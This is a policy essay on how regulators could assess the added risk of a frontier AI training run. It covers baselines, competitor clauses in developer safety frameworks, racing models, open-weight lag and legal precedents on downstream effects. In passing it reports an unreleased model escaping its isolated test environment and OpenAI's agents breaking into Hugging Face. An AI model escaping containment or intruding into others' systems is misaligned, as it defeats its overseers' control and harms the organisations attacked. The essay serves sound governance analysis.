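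Version 3.1 also introduces a lower tier of danger for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the clause now applies there too. Google DeepMind does not list competitors' safeguards among the factors for judging the deployment of models that could speed up AI research or escape human control. This fits the GovAI analysis, which found the comparison least defensible for loss of control. However, the company may treat its security against theft as adequate in all these areas if it matches that of similar models.

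A footnote in the same framework defines the misuse thresholds relative to "a baseline without generative AI". Google DeepMind therefore uses that baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. It may use a baseline that includes generative AI to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable, and this second decision determines whether the model is released to the public.

The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is stricter. Before adjusting its own requirements, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, and the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

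Another passage in the framework may matter more in daily practice. Whenever OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not require a public announcement when the group does this, so an outsider could not tell how much a competitor's carelessness had contributed to an ordinary approval.

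In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and EU rules. Under this framework, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, which is a true pre-AI baseline. The corresponding tier for cyberattacks refers to the removal of "existing bottlenecks" and has no date, so the baseline can move as attackers acquire better tools. The framework's criteria for accepting risk contain no competitor clause, but OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

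That basis may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began revising the framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still applied the framework and concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Anyone assessing an OpenAI model should check whether the version in force at the time keeps the marginal risk clause.

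### A fixed baseline and a current one

A regulator should require two baselines in each study, one fixed at the end of 2021 and the other reflecting the world on the day of the assessment.

The first baseline is the present world with only the AI available in 2021. The assessor keeps the AI fixed but updates everything else, such as the price of laboratory equipment or the number of hospitals with vulnerable computers. This answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that fixed standards ignore changes unrelated to AI. The year 2021 is better than 2023 because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. OpenAI already uses 2021 for biological and chemical risks, and Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, is similar.

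The assessor uses this baseline to measure the combined risk from all models, including the example run and the other four. This figure reveals creep, and a regulator needs it to judge whether the total risk is acceptable.

The second baseline is the set of models people can use now, with their safeguards as they work in practice. It shows what the example run would change and which precautions would help. If the new model adds one point to the pathogen success rate, and stronger screening of users would remove most of that point, the developer should introduce the screening even if older models account for most of the total.

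The regulator needs a rule for cases where the two comparisons support different conclusions. A small rise over current models should never by itself justify weaker safeguards while the total rise since 2021 exceeds what the regulator accepts. Nor should an assessor attribute the whole total to one run. In the pathogen example, the study would report that AI has raised the success rate by six points since 2021, one of them from the example run.

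The fixed baseline will become harder to measure. By 2026, volunteers who are allowed to use the internet but not AI will still come across pages written by AI, and soon few will remember how they worked without it. Assessors will have to rely more on records from before 2022 and on expert estimates, with wider margins of error. If the regulator has to choose a later date, it should publish the old and new series side by side for some years, as statisticians do when they change the base year of a price index.

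The Forum also complains that a fixed standard penalises careful developers. This objection has some force if one company adopts the standard alone, but much less if a regulator applies it to everyone. Foreign developers may remain outside the regulator's reach, so the study could reveal a total that no single government can bring down, but a government would still be better off knowing this.

### Counting runs that rivals keep secret

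The assessor could add the other four planned runs to the total, which makes the risk look larger, or include them in the baseline as things that will happen anyway, which makes the example run's contribution look smaller. If all five developers included the other four runs in their baselines, each would conclude that its own run adds nothing.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* pointed out in 2024 that if a developer is allowed to take account of the risk it expects from competitors' future systems, each company may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. This reasoning is a version of the substitution argument, the claim that an activity adds no harm because someone else would do it anyway.

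The regulator can avoid the problem by counting planned runs in the total but never in the current baseline. A competitor's model would enter the current baseline only after its release. The regulator would then repeat the comparison for the example run before the resulting model goes on the market.

When developers keep their training runs secret, the best approach is probably to assume that any developer that has trained a frontier model in the past 18 months will start another run within the year, comparable in size to the largest planned run that the regulator knows of. Chip orders, electricity contracts and the intervals between past releases may justify a different assumption. A developer that objects can replace the assumption by giving its real plans to the regulator in confidence. A company planning a smaller run would have a reason to do this, because counting the smaller run would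 leave more room under any limit on the total.

One office should make this estimate for the general assessment and give all five assessors the same combined figure. It should publish only a rounded total, because four competitors could easily work out one another's plans from an exact one.

| Activity | In the total since 2021 | In the current baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Models in use and weights already released | Yes | Yes |
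| Withdrawn models with no surviving copies | No | No |
| Runs under way or disclosed to the regulator | Yes | No |
| Secret runs that the regulator expects | Yes, as a separate estimate | No |

Suppose two of the other four developers disclose their plans and two do not. If each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, the run being assessed and the two disclosed runs have a combined chance of about 3.0 per cent. Assuming that the other two developers also go ahead raises this to 4.9 per cent, or to about 4.5 per cent if the regulator thinks each of their runs is only 80 per cent likely to happen. The study should give the figures with and without the assumed runs, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on a guess.

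The estimate only describes the conditions into which the developer of the example run will release its model. The developer has to allow for those conditions, much as a builder on a flood plain has to allow for the houses that others are likely to build upstream. The developer may complain that it has to answer for plans it knows nothing about, and it would be right if the regulator held it responsible for the whole 4.9 per cent. After a year, the regulator should compare its assumptions with the runs that took place and correct the next estimate.

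## Estimating what a run adds to racing

If the example run looks likely to produce a much better model, the other four developers may start their own runs earlier or spend less time testing. An assessor who treats those four runs as fixed will miss the added risk.

A run adds risk in this way only if its model can do something no available model can. Rivals must also see or expect this, and they may well expect it before training ends, since chip orders and executives' hints make a large run hard to hide. At least one rival must then change a decision, such as its starting date or how many weeks it sets aside for testing, in a way that makes an accident more likely. A rival that starts three months early but tests for as long as before adds less danger than one that keeps its schedule and drops half its tests, although an earlier start also leaves less time for safety research to catch up.

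### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of this process. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

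A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a team gains little by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because it wins one time in n and then faces the added danger. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster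 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 3.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 4 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 40% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 48% | 54% |

In this example, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster by between 6 and 15 percentage points. The chance also rises when teams know each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every capability is public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that knows a rival is close behind takes few precautions.

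Neither result always holds. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field. When both enmity and µ are low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Lower enmity always makes the race safer, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge. But merging reduces competition, which "helps prevent a concentration of power", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

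The model has one race with one prize, and only the winner's AI can do harm. Real developers release new models every few months, the losers stay in business, and any of their models can cause an accident. The percentages in the table therefore don't indicate actual risk, but the model is useful for showing which conditions make racing worse.

Later models qualify this result. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han and colleagues (2020) modelled developers competing over many rounds. They found that developers who ignore safety tend to come out ahead if somebody can win soon. If winning takes longer, more risk-taking would benefit society under some conditions, so a rule that slows everyone could do harm. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that teams can put more effort into safety when they learn they are far apart, but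 cut back on it when they learn they are close.

These results give regulators another reason to collect training plans in confidence and publish only a rounded total. Five developers that could read one another's schedules might race harder. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also hinder the trust developers would need to agree on a slower pace.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

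Few developers have said in writing that their precautions depend on their rivals, but Anthropic has done so in some detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pausing development if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

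The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. It describes the industry-wide measures as necessary to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them on its own.

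An appendix covers three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
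- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against careless rivals, when the pressure to cut precautions is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

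An assessor can't attribute the whole revision to racing, because Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons when it announced the new version. It said that its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the previous version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax in that case, but it now starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead.

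Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI's blog, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Even so, they came to see the revision more favourably than they did at first, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and partly because it lowered no existing safeguard and added regular public reports on risk.

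Their worry about other companies matters most to an assessor, because developers that expect one another to be careless may all become careless. But Anthropic's revision shows only that a developer plans around its rivals in general. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it doesn't name a particular run that prompted the change.

Anthropic's new reports may provide better evidence. If the company judges that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Such a report would document a rival's influence on a specific decision. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

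### Release dates and testing periods

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and about a week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had announced before R1's release that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away. The launch date is therefore very little evidence that R1 sped up o3-mini, though Altman's remark is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to respond.

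Testing periods matter more for safety. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to test new models, down from several months. People familiar with the process linked this to pressure to release quickly and stay competitive. This is close to the behaviour an assessor is looking for, but the report relies on unnamed sources and does not link the shorter testing to any one competitor's model.

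The two companies also slowed down at times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September. Siddiqui thought a consensus might be hard to reach.

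On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not worried about this.

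These delays show that developers can resist the pressure to race, at least for some weeks. One company's pause may not have led to the other's, because both faced the same security incidents and public criticism that year.

### Indicators an assessor could use

An assessor could begin with the run's expected lead, in months, over the best existing model. If rivals would probably match the new model within a month, they have little new reason to hurry. A six-month lead might alarm them, but it might also persuade them that they can't catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding suggests that a large gap can reduce the pressure, so a bigger lead doesn't always mean more racing. Before training, the assessor can only forecast the lead.

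Rivals' past response times are easier to measure. The assessor can list earlier frontier releases and count the days until each competitor released something comparable. Releases are so frequent that coincidence is a serious problem. If four rivals each release a model every 90 days, on unrelated schedules, there is about a 49 per cent chance that at least one will release a model in the two weeks after any given date. The assessor should compare response times with each rival's usual interval and check whether the rival had already announced its release date.

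Releases can also speed up for reasons other than competition. According to ABC News, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A developer whose tools have improved that much will release sooner even if its competitors do nothing.

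Public announcements can reveal a motive, as Altman's remark about R1 did. But they are unreliable evidence of conduct, since executives have reasons to sound fast to investors and careful to regulators. A company may also react without announcing it.

The most useful indicator would be the number of days each developer spends testing a model between the end of training and its release. It is closest to the harm, but companies seldom publish it, so the regulator would have to require disclosure. A shorter period may only mean that the developer has automated its tests or that the new model differs little from the last one.

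None of these indicators proves causation on its own. A regulator that updates its register of planned runs every quarter could get better evidence by comparing rivals' plans before and after they learn of the example run. Suppose a rival cuts its registered testing period from eight weeks to six soon after the announcement. The regulator can ask the rival why, in confidence, and check whether developers that had no reason to react also changed their plans. If they did, something else, such as an early delivery of chips, is the more likely explanation.

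### The indirect risk of the example run

If each of the five runs has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, the other four have a combined risk of 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. If the example run leads all four rivals to cut their testing, and each one's risk rises to 2.5 per cent, their combined risk rises to 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 9.6 per cent. The example run then indirectly adds about 1.9 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as its own 2 per cent.

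One way to justify the rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent is to assume that a model would have a 4 per cent risk without testing, and that eight weeks of tests and repairs remove half of it. If the benefit grows evenly with time, six weeks remove only three-eighths, which leaves 2.5 per cent. The first weeks of testing probably find the most obvious faults, so losing the last two might raise the risk by less than this. But testers may leave the search for rare and serious failures until the last weeks.

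The result depends heavily on how many rivals react and how strongly.

| Rivals' response | Combined risk of the four rivals | Indirect addition |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.8% | None |
| One rival's risk rises to 2.5% | 8.2% | 0.5 points |
| Each rival has an even chance of a rise to 2.5% | 8.7% | 0.9 points |
| All four rise to 2.5% | 9.6% | 1.9 points |
| All four rise to 3% | 11.5% | 3.7 points |

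Because the evidence in 2026 is weak, the assessor should publish a range like this and say which row seems most likely. A single figure would suggest more precision than anyone has. Leaving the effect out would amount to assuming that the first row is correct.

The assessor must also avoid counting the same pressure more than once. The rivals respond to one another as well as to the example run, and their 2 per cent already includes some of that pressure. If all five assessors attributed 1.9 points of racing to their own run, they would report a total of 9.5 points, although the developers may have cut their testing only once. The office that prepares the general assessment should therefore estimate the total racing effect, and each study should report only the part that would disappear without its run.

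### Whether rivals' choices count

The developer of the example run may object that it can't be responsible for what other companies decide. Nobody forces a rival to drop two weeks of testing, and the rival is still fully responsible if its model causes an accident.

Rivals may be to blame for how they respond to a training run, but an assessment forecasts the run's effects, including those responses. A planner who studies a new shopping centre counts the traffic it will attract, even though every driver chooses to go there. When an effect depends on a third party's decision, courts often ask whether that decision was foreseeable. If a rival has written in its safety policy that it may relax its safeguards when competitors do, its response is at least partly foreseeable.

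The objection is stronger for remedies. The developer can change how it announces the run, how long it waits before using the new model to speed up its next one, and whether it shares its safety methods, but it can't make a competitor test for eight weeks. A government can if the competitor is subject to its law. A minimum testing period for all five developers would remove much of the indirect risk without stopping the example run. The study should therefore separate competitors the regulator has authority over from those it doesn't.

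### Whether a careful leader slows the race

Some developers claim the opposite, that their presence at the frontier makes everyone safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that a precaution is workable and competitors copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and that those companies then almost always became more interested in the practices.

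There is some support for this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies introduced similar filters to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted such frameworks. But governments were also asking for them at the AI summits of 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic's example can't be the only cause. A company can also adopt a framework without slowing down.

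Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension", because a leader has more influence on others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards both superintelligence and better safety. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", and especially because Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without being first. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar complaint from some safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic. They argue that the company has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

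On this evidence, a careful leader can improve rivals' safeguards, but there is little to show that it slows them down. The two effects can also occur together. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the narrower claim that a team with a large lead can take more safety precautions itself. In its appendix, Anthropic promises to do so, but only for as long as its lead lasts.

A developer that wants credit for slowing the race should have to meet the same standard of proof as an assessor who says the developer is speeding it up. The developer could point to a rival that adopted a specific safeguard, show that the rival had no earlier plan to do so, and estimate the benefit. If the example run's developer published a method that lowered each rival's risk from 2 to 1.9 per cent, the four rivals' combined risk would fall by about 0.4 percentage points. The study should count that reduction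 only if the developer needed the run to publish the method.

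## Estimating what a run adds to the spread of capabilities

Even if no rival changes its schedule, other people may gain the new model's abilities, possibly without its developer's safeguards. To estimate this effect, an assessor must work out how an ability would spread from the example run, how soon, and how much later it would have spread without the run.

### How a capability spreads

Capabilities spread fastest when the developer releases the weights, which ends its ability to monitor or ban users, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute. Before training starts, the assessor can compare the release plan with what the developer did with earlier models. The weights may be released at short notice. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised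 the weights by 27 July. A licence offers little protection against misuse. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but this won't stop a criminal from using a private copy.

Even if a developer keeps its weights private, a competitor can reproduce some of the model's ability by training on its answers. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The accusation doesn't establish how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from Anthropic, if any did. The assessor can find out in advance how many customers will have access, whether the developer will check who they are, and how often it caught people collecting answers in bulk from its last model.

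Methods spread through papers and people who change jobs. The developer can list the new techniques the run depends on and mark those it intends to publish. It can also count the employees who know the important details. If 150 people know them and 10 per cent leave each year, about 15 will take that knowledge elsewhere within a year. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

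Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the same file as a public release would, though other people benefit only if the thief passes it on. The assessor can check how many people and machines will have access to the weights and ask for the results of independent attempts to break in, but will still have to use judgement to estimate the probability of theft.

A successful run also shows that something is possible, which saves other developers from spending money on approaches that don't work. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed a model that reasoned at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model of the same kind, in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score. Knowing that the approach worked may have helped DeepSeek, but so may imitation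 or its own research. Before a run, the assessor can at least check whether any existing model has shown the expected ability. The four rivals will learn little from the run if one has, or if they all already expect to achieve that ability.

### How far open-weight models trail

Since outsiders can rarely separate these channels, the assessor also needs a measure of their combined effect. The usual one is the open-weight lag, the time between the first closed model to reach a given level of ability and the first downloadable model to match it. The lag also depends on how fast open developers progress on their own.

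Raschka calculates the lag between open and closed models with an index that combines many tests. For each major open model, he counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag could be longer if those models were counted.

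A lag measured on the day an open model is released can mislead an assessor, because the release has just narrowed the gap. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. An assessor needs to know how long a given closed model keeps its lead. On Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5 came out around 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on 4 November. Open developers took up to 148 days to overtake Fable 5, more than twice Kimi's lag at release.

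The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. Under a stricter statistical rule, which would count an open model as having caught up only if it scored higher, the average would be six months.

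Estimates for one model can differ just as much. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared it with closed models on a general index. AISI tested it on short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks against computer networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured both its cyber and overall ability in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

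| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (British test) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Cyber ability (American test) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Overall ability (American test) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (British test) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

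One reason for the disagreement is that developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. CAISI saw a similar pattern in software engineering. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on a well-known public test, against 87 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. On a test CAISI had kept private, the scores were 42 and 61 per cent.

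The estimate also depends on which abilities are compared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in one kind of coding test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later by British and American government testers, found that it was well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so on about 20.

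It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the newer GLM-5.3 against the closed frontier. The 6–7 month estimate might mean the gap had stopped narrowing, but Barry used a different index from AISI's.

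For the example run, the assessor should measure the lag on the specific dangerous ability, preferably with private tests. A general index might give a date for the danger that is months too early.

### Whether other people's use counts

Even a good estimate of the spread may not belong in the study, because other people spread the capability and do most of the harm. The ICJ mentioned downstream effects in paragraph 298 but largely left open whether a study should include them when others cause them. Two national supreme courts have given more definite answers about oil. Neither decision applies to AI, but their reasoning is useful.

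Surrey County Council allowed a company to extract oil for an estimated 20 years. The company's environmental impact assessment counted only greenhouse gases released at the site. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Sarah Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the majority held that the emissions from burning the oil were also effects of the project. Both sides had agreed that burning was "not merely likely, but inevitable", and the emissions were easy to calculate. The judges divided three to two, and the Court quashed the permission, according to Freeths' *The Finch case and its potential effects*.

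Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, contrasted oil with materials such as steel, which have many possible uses. He found no "element of conjecture or speculation" about what would happen to the oil (quoted by Freshfields). The judgment also placed no geographical limit on the effects that an EIA must cover.

In this respect, a frontier model is more like steel than oil, since most people who use it do no harm. But an AI developer, unlike a steelmaker, can test its product for criminal uses, such as helping people break into networks. An assessor can combine the results with crime records to roughly estimate the harm. Under *Finch*, the argument for counting misuse is therefore weaker than the argument for counting emissions from oil, but it gets stronger as the tests improve.

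The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2025. A federal board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and a lower court had faulted the board for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court ruled that the board did not have to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) adds that an agency may leave out projects beyond its control.

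All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) notes that they split five to three on the reasons. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three, relied on the narrower ground that the board had no legal power to reject the railway because of what people might do with the oil. The majority accepted that a project's own effects count even if they appear far away or much later, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downriver. The decision sets only a minimum, and the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL) points out that an agency may still choose to study the effects of other projects.

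How these decisions bear on a training run depends largely on the release plan. If the developer intends to publish the weights, some people running copies without safeguards is practically inevitable. The study should include that effect, as it would the burning of the oil in *Finch*, along with an estimate of misuse. The developer could cite *Seven County* and object that these users are separate from it, just as the refineries were separate from the railway that supplied them. But the railway would only have carried someone else's oil, whereas the developer makes the model and decides who gets it.

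If the developer sells access and keeps the weights, misuse by its customers is still an effect of its service. A competitor's decision to imitate the model is further removed, because it involves another company's training run, perhaps in a country where the regulator has no authority, and it may not happen. *Seven County* would let an agency leave imitation out, and *Finch* gives only weak support for including it. The general assessment is the better place to estimate imitation, while the individual study examines the developer's precautions against it.

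A developer that plans to use the model only internally still has to guard against theft. Weak security is a fault in the project itself, like a badly built tank at a chemical works, so the study should cover it under either decision. *Seven County* would let the study leave out what former employees do for a new employer and what rivals learn from the run's success. Those effects again suit the general assessment.

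A parliament that wants these effects studied should say so in the law and authorize the regulator to set conditions on release because of them. That power would answer Sotomayor's objection.

### Three extra months

The UK Supreme Court also addressed the substitution argument. It cited United Nations research which found that each barrel of oil left in the ground reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the longer term, since other producers make up only part of the difference. With AI, substitution mostly means that forgoing a run delays the spread of capabilities. If the developer of the example run never trains its model, someone else will probably release a similar one later.

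Suppose that without the example run, open developers would release a downloadable model at the same level nine months after the planned launch date. With the run, they do so after six months, helped by imitation and departing staff. The run therefore adds three months of open availability, between the sixth and ninth months, and makes no difference to availability before or after that.

If open models at this level led to 40 additional serious break-ins a month, the run would account for 120 break-ins in total. An assessor who attributed to the run all the additional break-ins in the two years from the sixth month would report 960, eight times too many. An assessor who accepted that they would all have happened without the run would report none.

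| Release plan for the example run | Open models match it after | Extra exposure | Extra break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights released at launch | 0 months | 9 months | 360 |
| Public access, easy to imitate | 6 months | 3 months | 120 |
| Public access, hard to imitate | 8 months | 1 month | 40 |
| Secret internal use, no theft or leaks | 9 months | None | 0 |

The assessor can forecast the nine months from the past progress of open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If the new model could handle tasks five times as long as the best open model could at launch, open developers would need about 2.3 doublings, or nine months, to catch up. To do so in six months, they would have to double the task length every 2.6 months, 50 per cent faster. That would be a very large effect for one run,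 so an assessor who claims it should explain which channels would produce it.

The forecast may understate the example run's contribution, because open developers made their past progress while closed developers kept releasing better models for them to learn from. Without new models to learn from, they might need more than nine months. But if a rival released a similar model a month after the example run's, open developers could learn from that one instead, and the example run's contribution would be smaller. As with racing, the general assessment should cover the combined effect of all five runs, since five runs can't each take three months off a nine-month lag.

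Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag differed by more than three months, so an assessor who took the nine months from one index and the six from another might be measuring only the difference between the indexes. Both figures should come from the same test. Because the margin of error is wide, the study should give a range, perhaps one to five months.

Some months may also be more dangerous than others. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Defenders would probably have repaired fewer flaws by the seventh month than by the ninth, so the earliest exposure would do the most damage. Even a short exposure can have permanent consequences. If unguarded copies carried a 4 per cent annual chance of a catastrophe, three extra months would add about one percentage point to the total risk.

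### What faster diffusion is worth

The run would also bring the benefits of open models forward by three months, and the study should count them over the same period. AISI notes that users can run open models privately, adapt them and rely on them without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw them. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Open models can be much cheaper too. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small hospital could use the cheaper models to look for weaknesses in its own network, but criminals could also use them at the same price.

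For poorer countries and small languages, open models may be the only suitable ones. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava leaves from photos without a phone signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori. But the cassava model is small enough to run on a phone, and its users have little need for the example run's abilities. The largest open models are much harder to use independently. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights would need 1.4 terabytes of memory. Most organisations in poorer countries would have to rent it from a hosting company, although they could choose among several.

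The spread of capabilities also benefits defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

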